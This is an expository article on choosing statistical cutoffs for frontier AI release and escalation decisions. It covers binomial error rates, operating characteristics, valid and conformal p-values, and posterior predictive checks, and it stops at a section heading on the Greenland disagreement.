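# Statistical design of release and escalation thresholds for frontier model evaluations

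## How an evaluation score becomes a decision

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it could help people build chemical or biological weapons, mount serious cyberattacks or automate AI research. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, examine it further, or add safeguards. Any test score contains measurement error, so some of these decisions will be wrong, and it is possible to calculate how often.

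### Frameworks and thresholds

Many developers set out in advance how they will act on evaluation results. They do this in a frontier safety framework, a published protocol for testing their models for severe risks and limiting the risks they find. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

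The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a threshold as a notion of risk, fixed in advance, that indicates when a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. Fixing the threshold early gives developers more time to build safeguards against weapons or cyber risks, which may take a long time. It also makes developers easier to hold to account and keeps safety decisions from becoming ad hoc.

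A developer could state such a threshold in terms of the computing power used in training, the estimated risk to society, or the outcomes it wants to prevent. Most developers instead use the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a compromise because computing power is easy to measure but only loosely connected with harm, while risk matters most but can't yet be estimated well. As Koessler and colleagues (2024) describe capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a developer may go ahead with a risky activity if the model's capabilities are below the threshold, or if they are above it and adequate safety measures are in place.

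The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two decisions made in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it does, the developer applies a second threshold, which is whether the remaining risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. Only the first decision follows more or less directly from a capability score, and it is the one discussed here.

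In practice, the first question has its own stages. A developer may start with cheap automated benchmarks and move on to expert red-teaming or trials with human participants only if the benchmark results warrant it. The same score can therefore be used in two kinds of rule. A release rule states which results permit deployment, and an escalation rule states which results require further testing, review or stronger safeguards. A rule "acts" when it withholds release or triggers escalation.

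People still make the final decision. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, designated decision-makers weigh the results and are accountable for the go/no-go decision. But whenever a number determines whether a model moves to the next stage of testing, someone has applied a rule to it, whether or not the rule is written down.

### The threshold and the cutoff

The word "threshold" often refers to two different things. A capability threshold is a level of true capability, which no one observes directly. A cutoff is the value of the trigger statistic, a number computed from test results, at which the developer acts. A developer who wants to act on models that succeed at 10% of some class of dangerous tasks has chosen a capability threshold. The developer must still choose a cutoff, such as a score of 4%, 10% or 20%, and the best one is not necessarily 10%.

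There is little published guidance on that choice. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question, and its report on capability assessments gives no detailed guidance on when capabilities become concerning enough to warrant safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies' thresholds differ substantially and often rest on internal proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one.

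Sampling error is only one reason a score can differ from a model's capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble what the model will meet in use, and good behaviour on the test must carry over to cases outside it. She also points out that the observed rate depends on the prompting method, the scoring rule and the sampling protocol as well as on the model. A capable model can therefore score low if the tester is unskilled, which is why *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats such test results as estimates of a lower bound on what a system can do. The calculations below address only Kaur's first condition and make the optimistic assumption that the other two hold.

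### Fifty tasks and a threshold of 10%

Suppose a developer has a large population of tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability, and draws 50 at random. The model gets one attempt at each and either passes or fails. The capability threshold is a true success rate of 10% over the whole population. These invented figures keep the arithmetic simple.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance over the whole population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. A developer worried about misuse presumably cares about generalized accuracy, since an attacker's problem is unlikely to be one of the 50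 in the test.

Take a model exactly at the threshold. Because the tasks are random draws, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, however much the tasks vary in difficulty, and the number of successes follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ successes}) = \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k}.$$

The average is 5 successes, but the chance of exactly 5 is only 18%, and there is a 97% chance of getting between 1 and 9. The same model can score 2% or 18% depending on which tasks the developer happens to draw and how the attempts go.

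The obvious rule is to act if the model scores 10% or more, which means 5 or more successes. But a model whose true success rate is exactly 10% will score 4 or fewer, and so pass, 43% of the time.

Adding tasks reduces errors about models away from the threshold, but the decision about a model exactly at it remains close to a toss-up. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, study the same kind of rule in manufacturing, where a buyer approves a production process if an index of its quality, estimated from perhaps 20 to 50 parts, reaches a fixed value such as 1.33. They prove that when the true index equals the required value, the chance of approval tends to one half as the sample grows. A larger sample narrows the range of true values around the boundary where the outcome is close to a toss-up. The width of that range shrinks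 with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many parts. Similarly, with 500 tasks, the "10% or more" rule would still act on a model at exactly 10% only a little over half the time, but it would almost never be wrong about a model at 5% or 15%.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range around a single result. The method for computing it is designed so that, over many repeated evaluations, the range contains the true value at least a stated share of the time, commonly 95%. If a model passes 5 of 50 tasks, the standard exact method gives an interval from 3.3% to 21.8%. That score is compatible with capability at a third of the threshold or at twice the threshold.

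### Tests and their two errors

Statistical testing offers a more deliberate way of choosing the cutoff. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data make it hard to maintain. Let the null hypothesis be that the model's true success rate is no higher than 10%, and suppose the model passes 8 tasks, a score of 16%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. At a true rate of 10%, the highest the null hypothesis allows, 8 or more successes turn up 12% of the time, so the p-value is 0.12. (It is not the probability that the model is safe, which would also depend on how plausible danger was before the test.)

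The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a level chosen beforehand, often 0.05. Here 9 successes give a p-value of 0.058, slightly too high to reject, and 10 give 0.025. The cutoff is therefore 10 successes, a score of 20%, even though the capability threshold is 10%.

Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how far the model's true success rate is above the threshold. With the cutoff at 10 successes, power is 96% for a model whose true rate is 30%. For a model at 20%, which is twice the threshold, power is only 56%, so the test misses such a model 44% of the time.

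The terms "type I error" and "type II error" can mislead in this field because their meaning depends on the null hypothesis, not on which error causes harm. If the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, a type I error is a false alarm. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, and the data have to show it is safe, a type I error is the release of a dangerous model. Both conventions are in use. JMP's *OC Curves for Acceptance Sampling Options*, a page in a statistics software manual, uses type I error for rejecting a good lot, while Jiang and Yang use it for accepting a bad process. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), which covers the release of output from automated AI systems, also classes false release as a type I error.

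Naming the two errors by their consequences keeps their meanings the same whichever hypothesis is the null. A false alarm occurs when the rule treats a model as dangerous when its true capability is below the threshold. A missed danger occurs when the rule clears a model whose true capability is at or above the threshold.

### Operating characteristics

A decision rule's chance of error depends on the model's true capability, which is unknown, so no single error rate describes the rule. Evaluators can instead compute the probability that the rule triggers action at each true capability the model might have. These probabilities are the rule's operating characteristics.

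The idea comes from factory inspection. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the simplest scheme, in which an inspector draws *n* items from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than *c* are defective. A curve shows the probability of acceptance for each true proportion of defectives. A suite of 50 pass-or-fail tasks has the same structure, with each success at a dangerous task counting as a defect. The table gives the probability that the rule is triggered for three possible cutoffs.

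| True success rate | Cutoff: 2 successes | Cutoff: 5 successes | Cutoff: 10 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 72% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 97% | 57% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 99.7% | 89% | 21% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 98% | 56% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

The entries in the 2% and 5% rows are false alarm rates. In the rows for 10% and above, the missed danger rate is 100% minus the entry. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers. With a cutoff of 2 successes, the rule catches nearly every model at the threshold, but it also stops 72% of models with half that capability. With a cutoff of 10, it almost never stops the weaker models, but it misses 79% of those at 15%.

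Which column looks sensible depends on what the rule triggers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may err towards sending too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. The first column might be tolerable for an escalation rule that only adds a week of testing, but its false alarms would do more harm if the rule decided release.

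Choosing the cutoff carefully cannot overcome the limits of the data. A rule that always acts never misses a danger but is useless, and *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* makes the same point about a system that never releases anything. The paper also proves that a rule can favour good cases over bad ones only to the extent that the distribution of evidence differs between them. With the 50 tasks, the best cutoff for telling a model with a 5% success rate from one with a 10% success rate is 4 successes, which gives a false alarm rate of 24% and a missed danger rate of 25%. These rates sum to 49%, the lowest total that the limit allows for any rule based on these 50 results.

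Industrial practice accepts this and leaves a gap between a quality level that should normally pass and a worse one that should normally fail. The user chooses both levels and sets a tolerable risk of error at each, as *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains. With levels of 5% and 20%, the cutoff of 5 successes works fairly well, giving 10% false alarms at the lower level and 2% missed dangers at the upper. Between those levels the rule does not reliably give either result, and a developer who needs a sharper answer there has to run more tasks.

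The reasoning so far assumes that the score is simple and has a known distribution, and that the developer runs the suite once and then makes one decision. Real evaluations seldom meet these assumptions, which raises three questions. Which statistics can support a cutoff with a known error rate, given that many of the numbers evaluators compute only describe how poorly a statistical model fits the data? Should the data have to refute the hypothesis that the AI model is safe, or the hypothesis that it is dangerous? How do the error rates change when the developer runs the suite several times, or runs it again at every new checkpoint?

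## Valid p-values: what gives a cutoff a known false alarm rate

A developer can put a cutoff on almost any number computed from evaluation results, but it is harder to know how often a harmless model would cross it by chance. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) addresses this problem for systems that forecast with stated uncertainty, such as a robot estimating its own position. The usual checks on these forecasts produce a continuous score, and a person has to judge whether it is good enough. Valentin argues that a deployment specification needs a pass-or-fail verdict with a controlled rate of false rejection. Comparing a p-value with a cutoff can supply that verdict, provided the p-value is valid.

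### The validity condition

Keep the null hypothesis that the model's true success rate is no higher than 10%. A p-value is valid if

$$P(p \le a) \le a \quad \text{for every } a \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, take this as the definition of a p-value. The false alarm guarantee follows in one step: if the rule acts whenever *p* is at or below 0.05, then it acts on a model that satisfies the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. (In a rule-out test, where the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, the same inequality limits missed dangers instead.)

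The words "every distribution" are there because the null hypothesis covers many possible models. The true success rate could be 10%, 3% or zero, and the developer doesn't know which. Farzaneh and Simeone compute the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under each distribution in the null, and take the largest. For the 50 tasks, the chance of getting *k* or more successes rises with the true success rate, so it is largest at exactly 10%, and the developer only has to calculate it there.

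The developer also has to fix the level *a* before seeing the data. Suppose the model passes nine tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.058, and the developer then decides that 6% is a sensible level. The 5% guarantee no longer applies, because the rule is now "act at 5%, or a bit above if the result is close". Farzaneh and Simeone note more generally that setting the level equal to the observed p-value gives no guarantee.

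### Why a p-value is uniform under the null

Let *T* be a continuous trigger statistic, with larger values more suspicious, and suppose for now that the null hypothesis allows only one distribution. Define $G(t) = P(T \ge t)$ under that distribution. The p-value is $p = G(T)$, the probability under the null of a value at least as large as the one observed.

Now choose any level *a*, and let $t_a$ be the value for which $G(t_a) = a$. Since *G* falls as *t* rises, *p* is at or below *a* exactly when *T* is at or above $t_a$. Therefore

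$$P(p \le a) = P(T \ge t_a) = G(t_a) = a.$$

So *p* is uniform between 0 and 1. The most extreme 5% of null results get p-values up to 0.05, the next 5% get p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, and so on. This holds whatever the shape of *T*'s distribution, so a developer can use the same level for a count of solved tasks and for an expert's rating, even though the raw numbers aren't comparable.

A trigger's false alarm rate stays within its nominal level as long as small p-values are no more common than under a uniform distribution when the null hypothesis is true, so exact uniformity isn't necessary. Statisticians call a p-value conservative if small values are less common than that. A trigger that uses a conservative p-value raises fewer false alarms than its nominal level permits, but it will usually also miss dangerous models more often, because its cutoff is stricter than the guarantee requires.

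### What whole-number scores cost

A score out of 50 is a whole number, so its p-value can only take certain values and can't be exactly uniform. For several cutoffs, the table shows the false alarm rate at the boundary of the null hypothesis and the chance of catching a model at twice the capability threshold.

| Cutoff (successes) | Acts at a true rate of 10% | Acts at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
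| 8 | 12.2% | 81% |
| 9 | 5.8% | 69% |
| 10 | 2.45% | 56% |
| 11 | 0.9% | 42% |
| 14 | 0.03% | 11% |

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which designs audits of companies that may be secretly substituting one AI model for another, states the standard rule for an exact binomial test. The cutoff is the smallest count for which the probability of scoring that high or higher, under the null hypothesis, is at most the chosen level. At the 5% level, this gives the example's cutoff of ten, with a true false alarm rate of 2.45% at the boundary and a lower rate for weaker models. The boundary rate is about half of what the 5% level permits, which partly explains why power at 20% is only 56%.

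One theoretical fix is to randomise. If the developer always acted on ten successes and acted on nine with probability 76%, the false alarm rate at the boundary would be exactly 5% and power at 20% would rise to 66%. But I doubt any developer would want to explain to a regulator that it cleared a model because of a random draw. A more practical option is to choose one of the attainable false alarm rates before the test, for example 5.8% with a cutoff of nine.

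*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* points out that power can also fall when the sample grows, because scores are whole numbers and the cutoff moves in jumps. With 48 tasks, nine successes are enough to reject at the 5% level, and the probability of detecting a model with a 20% success rate is 64%. With a 49th task, the cutoff rises to ten and power drops to 53%. The suite of 50 tasks is therefore less likely to detect such a model than a suite of 48. Anyone choosing the size of a suite should compute the exact power for several nearby sizes.

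Power of 56% or 64% is low for a safety test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power at a 5% level for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm. To meet that standard, the developer in the example would need about 140 tasks to catch a model at 20%. Published safety benchmarks also have low power. Kaur simulated how often each of eight suites would detect that one model gives unsafe answers half as often as another, when the worse model does so 1% of the time. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. As she notes, comparing two models is harder than putting a limit on one model's rate, so the same suites may do better at setting a limit.

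### Calculating or simulating the null distribution

The binomial calculation is exact only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the 50 tasks are ten groups of five near-copies, and a model that passes one task in a group passes all five. A model with a 10% pass rate then scores ten or more whenever it passes at least two groups, which happens 26% of the time. The binomial calculation would still give a score of ten a p-value of 0.0245. To keep false alarms below 5%, the developer would have to raise the cutoff to 20 successes.

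That case is extreme, but weaker dependence causes similar problems. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) models a release gate that clears a model only if it passes every test. In one configuration, achieving the same result takes 8 tests when their errors are independent and 5,182 when the underlying correlation is 0.5. With 5,182 tests, the gate clears fewer than one good model in ten. The paper advises teams to measure the dependence between their tests as well as the accuracy of each one.

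A developer who can't work out the distribution by hand can write a program that simulates results for a model at the boundary of the null hypothesis, including whatever grouping, partial credit or time limits the real suite has. The developer runs the program many times, and the p-value is the share of runs that score at least as high as the real model, counting the real result as one of the runs. If the program leaves out something important, such as the near-copies, the simulated p-value will be wrong in the same way as the binomial one. Unknown parameters in the null distribution add a further difficulty. Posterior predictive p-values fill them in from the same data they test, and don't always satisfy the validity condition.

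*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) studies software that reads a text piece by piece, looking for a watermark, a statistical pattern planted in a model's output to make it recognisable. The software uses e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. General theory gives a safe cutoff for e-values, but the paper replaces it with one tailored to the null distribution, using 4,999 reference sequences with no watermark. The new cutoff is set so that 249 of these sequences exceed it. With the new text counted as well, the false alarm rate is 250 out of 5,000, or exactly 5%. This cutoff requires about half as much evidence as the general one.

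A third possibility, useful when neither a calculation nor a simulation is available, is a mathematical bound. Farzaneh and Simeone show that any number at least as large as a valid p-value is also valid. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent scores anywhere between 0 and 1 and so covers tasks with partial credit. For the example it gives

$$p = e^{-2 \times 50 \times (\text{score} - 0.1)^2}$$

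for scores above 10%. Ten successes then have a p-value of 0.37 instead of 0.0245, and the rule doesn't act until the model passes 14 tasks. As the last row of the table shows, it hardly ever raises a false alarm, but it misses a model at 20% almost nine times in ten. The inequality is very general, and the developer pays for that generality in missed dangers.

### Ranking against reference cases

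There is a way to get a valid p-value without knowing the null distribution at all, if the developer has reference cases that satisfy the null hypothesis. With *m* references, score them in the same way as the new model and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of references scoring at least as high}}{m + 1}.$$

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this method, which belongs to a family of techniques called conformal inference, in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Their formula counts in the other direction because they treat low scores as suspicious. The method relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases doesn't change the joint distribution of their scores. If the new model is exchangeable with the references and there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold each of the *m* + 1 ranks. Then *p* is equally likely to be 1/(*m* + 1), 2/(*m* + 1) and so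 on up to 1, which satisfies the validity condition. Ties only make *p* larger, so the condition still holds. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new model itself. Without it, a model that outscored every reference would get a p-value of zero, which would happen too often for the condition to hold.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds whatever method produced the scores, so a developer could rank models on an expert panel's overall impression. A poor scoring method reduces power, though, and so does testing in the wrong direction. Farzaneh and Simeone give an example with nine reference values between −1.21 and 1.55 and a new value of 3.80. A rank p-value built to detect unusually small values is 1, while one built to detect unusually large values is 0.1, the smallest possible with nine references. Both p-values are valid, but only the second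 can reveal that the new value is unusually large.

Since the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*m* + 1), a rule at the 5% level can't act unless *m* is at least 19. With 18 references the smallest p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so every model would pass, however dangerous. With 19, the rule acts if the new model outscores every reference. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the false alarm rate, which imply that the rate is exactly 5% at 19, 39 or 59 references and lower in between. With 30 references, for example, the rule still acts only if the new model outscores all of them, so the false alarm rate is 1 in 31, or 3.2%.

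Bates and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of references, while a developer will probably build one set and use it for years. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that none of the 19 references falls in the top 10% of the null distribution. If that happens, the rule will raise false alarms on more than 10% of harmless models for as long as the developer keeps that set. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that remain valid for at least a chosen share of reference sets, with some loss of power. More references also help. With 199, the long-run false alarm rate would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%.

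### Why earlier models make poor references

A new model isn't exchangeable with the obvious references, the models its developer has already released without incident, because capability rises over time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in that month, and its o3 scored 147.1 the following April. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

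Suppose 19 earlier models have true success rates between 1% and 4% on the dangerous tasks, and a new one has a rate of 7%. If the suite is long enough to tell them apart, the new model ranks first, its p-value is 0.05, and the rule triggers, even though the model is below the 10% capability threshold. The same would happen at the next release and the one after it, so the false alarm rate would be close to 100%. The rule correctly rejects the hypothesis that the new model is like the earlier ones, but nobody believed that hypothesis to begin with.

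References can also cause the test to miss a dangerous model. If some of the earlier models were dangerous and nobody noticed, a new dangerous model may not outrank them. With two such models among the 19, a new model that outranks only the other 17 gets a p-value of 3/20, or 0.15, and passes. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses how outliers among the references make the p-values conservative.

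Ranking works much better when the tester can produce null cases on demand. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests whether an online service is running the model it advertises. The auditor has a copy of that model and can generate as many reference answers as the test needs. If the service is running the advertised model, its answers come from the same distribution as the references. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities has no such supply of references. It would need models just below the capability threshold that are otherwise similar to the new one, and an independent way of knowing that they are below it. For most developers, the binomial calculation, with a close look at dependence between tasks, seems more realistic.

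### Checking a rule on cases known to be null

A developer can check the finished rule's false alarm rate by applying the rule to cases where the null hypothesis is true and counting the alarms, whatever the source of the null distribution. Researchers in neighbouring fields do this routinely and often find that the actual rate differs from the nominal one.

*ByteMark* (2026) checks a watermark detector on text written by humans, where every detection is a false alarm. In theory, 2.28% of such texts exceed one of its cutoffs. For one statistic, 5.1% of Chinese texts and 4.0% of German texts did. These texts often repeat the same combinations of characters, and their scores were more spread out than the theory predicted. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found false alarm rates of 6.7% to 11%, against a nominal 5%, in a test for bias in the internal workings of language models.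 Widening the assumed spread of the null scores by 40% lowered the rate to between 1.7% and 4.1%. The corrected test still had a false alarm rate of 12% when the researchers drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680 and so included duplicates.

The check for the 50 tasks doesn't require a dangerous capability. The developer could find a large pool of ordinary tasks on which some model succeeds slightly less than 10% of the time, assemble many suites of 50 by the same procedure as the real one, and count how often the model scores ten or more. A rate well above 2.45% would suggest that the procedure tends to pick tasks that the model passes or fails together. The developer could also check levels other than the one in use. *Beyond χ²* (2026) runs its tests on 1,000 clean experiments and plots the actual rejection rate against the nominal one across a range of levels. Conservative tests fall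 below the diagonal, and a test that breaks the validity condition rises above it.

The observed false alarm rate is an estimate, so the developer should put an upper bound on the true rate. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a fault-detection rule on 20 fault-free components of a simulated system and saw no false alarms. If the true false alarm rate were *r*, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be $(1 - r)^{20}$. This falls to 5% when *r* is 13.9%, which is the exact 95% upper bound. The result met their preset limit of 20% but would not support a claim that the rate is at most 5%. A developer would need 59 null cases with no alarms, or 93 with one, to support that claim. The usual textbook interval is unsuitable here because it has zero width when there are no errors, as *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) points out.

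Larger checks give tighter bounds. In *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026) froze a rule for choosing which chemical compounds to measure again, then applied it to held-out data. The rule wrongly selected 206 of 4,453 compounds (4.6%), with an upper bound of 5.2%, below the preset limit of 7.5%. The bound rose to about 5.7% when they allowed for possible similarities between compounds tested on neighbouring plates.

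The null cases have to match the null distribution behind the cutoff, and being harmless is not enough. Zhu and Chang also ran a detector on fault-free data from three levels of customer demand. It raised 15 alarms out of 15 at the lowest level, none at the middle level and 14 out of 15 at the highest. The detector's reference data came from the middle level only, and it was meant to detect changes in conditions, so the pooled alarm rate of 64% is not its false alarm rate. A developer who checks an escalation rule on a much weaker model has the opposite problem. The rule will raise very few alarms, and the developer will learn little about the false alarm rate for a model just under the threshold.

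### What a small p-value does not measure

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. A model that passes 10 of 50 tasks scores 20%, twice the capability threshold, and has a p-value of 0.0245. A model that passes 1,100 of 10,000 tasks scores only 11%, but its p-value is about 0.0005. The second result is much stronger evidence that the true rate is above 10%, but it describes a much less capable model. Valentin notes the same problem with large validation sets, where a test rejects forecasts over errors too small to matter in practice, and recommends building an explicit tolerance into the hypothesis. A developer who doesn't care about the difference between 10% and 11% should likewise move the threshold rather than rely on a small sample to hide the difference. To judge how capable the model is, the developer needs the estimated success rate and its confidence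 interval.

A p-value is also not the probability that the model is safe. Suppose that 95% of the models a developer tests have a true success rate of 10% and the other 5% have a rate of 20%. With a cutoff of ten successes, the false alarm rate is 2.45%, yet 46% of the alarms will be false because far more models have the 10% rate. If the two kinds were equally common, only 4% of the alarms would be false, even though any given score would have the same p-value.

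A calibrated probability can also be mistaken for a p-value. *E-valuator* (2025), which deals with software that monitors AI agents and stops them when they seem to be failing, shows that stopping an agent whenever its estimated probability of success is at or below 1% doesn't necessarily limit false alarms to 1%. This is true even if the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that among all the tasks to which it assigns 30%, for instance, the agent succeeds 30% of the time. In an extreme case, an agent succeeds at 5 tasks in 1,000 and the monitor assigns 0.5% to every task. The monitor is then perfectly calibrated, but the rule stops every attempt, including the five that would have succeeded.

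## Measures of misfit and the dispute over calibrating them

A measure of misfit is a number that describes how far data depart from a statistical model's predictions, without any guarantee about how often it will exceed a given value. Evaluators produce such numbers whenever they fit a curve to the scores of earlier AI models and check how far a new score lies from it. A developer can set a cutoff on a measure of misfit as easily as on a valid p-value, but usually won't know how often chance alone will trigger the rule. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect that needs fixing.

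### Chi-squared distance and deviance

Chi-squared distance is the squared gap between an observed count and its prediction, divided by the variance that the statistical model predicts. If the predicted success rate is $p_0$ and an AI model passes *k* of *n* tasks, it equals

$$X^2 = \frac{(k - np_0)^2}{np_0(1-p_0)}.$$

For 10 successes in 50 tasks and a predicted rate of 10%, the squared difference between observed and expected successes, divided by the predicted variance, is 25/4.5, or 5.6. Deviance is twice the difference between the log-probability of the data under a statistical model that fits them perfectly and their log-probability under the statistical model being tested. For the same result, it is 4.4.

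Neither number shows the direction of the misfit. An AI model that passes no tasks is also five successes away from the prediction, so its chi-squared distance is the same, 5.6, and its deviance is 10.5. A rule based on either number would stop the weakest possible AI model at least as readily as one scoring twice the capability threshold. The binomial p-value avoids this problem because only high scores count as extreme.

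Both numbers also grow with the amount of data. Greenland (2023) shows in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* that, for normally distributed measurements, the systematic part of the chi-squared distance is the sample size times the squared error of the prediction, divided by the variance. Success rates behave similarly. If the prediction is 10% and the true rate is 12%, the average chi-squared distance is 1.4 with 50 tasks, 3.4 with 500 and 23 with 5,000. A common cutoff is 3.84, which a correct prediction exceeds about 5% of the time in large samples. The 50-task suite would seldom exceed this cutoff and the 5,000-task suite almost always would, although the prediction is off by two percentage points in both cases. Dividing by the number of tasks removes the growth, but small suites then produce large values by chance.

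If the developer fixes the prediction in advance, the analyst can easily convert a chi-squared distance into a p-value by calculating how often a correct prediction would produce a distance at least that large. The dispute is about the harder case, where the statistical model has unknown parameters that the analyst estimates from the data.

### Computing a posterior predictive p-value

A Bayesian analyst describes the unknown parameters with a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible before the data arrive. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that a new data set, generated by the fitted statistical model, would depart from the model's predictions at least as much as the real one does:

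$$P = \Pr\{f(D^*, \theta) \ge f(D, \theta) \mid D\}.$$

Here *D* is the real data set, *D*\* is a simulated replicate, *θ* stands for the parameters, and *f* is a discrepancy, any measure of misfit the analyst chooses. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2015), in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*, set out the usual calculation:

1. Fit the statistical model and draw many values of *θ* from the posterior distribution.
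2. For each value, simulate a replicated data set.
3. For each value, compute the discrepancy of the replicate and the discrepancy of the real data.
4. Report the share of draws in which the replicate's discrepancy is at least as large.

An analyst who has fitted a Bayesian model already has the draws for the first step, and the remaining steps are usually quick. The method also works with almost any discrepancy, including one that depends on the unknown parameters.

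The difficulty is that the analyst uses the real data twice, first to fit the posterior distribution that generates the replicates and then to compare with those replicates. If the test quantity is the sample mean and the fitted mean follows it closely, the replicated means scatter evenly around the observed one, so about half of them are larger whatever the data were.

Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-Values*, derive an exact formula for the posterior predictive p-value when the data are normal, the mean has a normal prior, and the discrepancy is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and ten observations, also with a standard deviation of 1, average 3. The formula gives a p-value of about 0.40, which looks unremarkable, but the prior and the statistical model together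 would produce an average at least that far from zero only 0.4% of the time. More data make the problem worse, because the p-value tends to 0.5 as the sample grows. The same happens in many other statistical models when the discrepancy measures the distance between an estimate and the true parameter.

The pull towards 0.5 disappears if the analyst knows the parameters almost exactly, or if the test quantity has the same distribution whatever the parameters are. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, calls a statistic a u-value if it is exactly uniform between 0 and 1 when the statistical model is true. The posterior predictive p-value is a u-value, or nearly one, in these two cases but not in general.

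### Gelman's two examples

Gelman uses one example to defend the uncalibrated p-value and another to criticise it. In the first, the data are a single observation *y* from a normal distribution with unknown mean *θ* and standard deviation 1. He gives *θ* a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, which he intends to be vague. The observation is 500, five prior standard deviations from zero.

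The posterior distribution for *θ* is centred on 499.95, and replicates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The observation is only 0.05 above the centre, so the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486. The p-value would be as low as 0.025 only if the observation exceeded 28,000. Gelman also recalibrates the p-value so that it is uniform when both the prior and the data model are right, which gives a u-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

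He prefers 0.486. The u-value correctly shows that the observation conflicts with the prior, but the prior has almost no influence on the conclusion that *θ* is about 500, give or take 1. He points out that any prior scale from 50 to 5,000 would lead to nearly the same conclusion. Over that range, the u-value would rise from about 10⁻²³ to 0.46. If an analyst picked the scale for convenience, the calibration would depend on an arbitrary choice.

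In the second example, the statistical model assumes 1,000 independent normal observations, but 990 of them are missing. To check the skewness of the full data set, the analyst fills in the missing values from the fitted model and compares the completed data with replicates. Since 99% of the completed data come from the model being checked, the p-value stays near 0.5 even if the ten real observations are plainly skewed. Gelman calls this check essentially useless and argues, without running a simulation, that a recalibrated version would work. He advises avoiding discrepancies that depend heavily on imputed information. In this example, the skewness of the ten real observations alone would give a good p-value. A developer would have the same problem if experts graded ten transcripts and a statistical model supplied the other 990 grades.

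### The disagreement with Greenland

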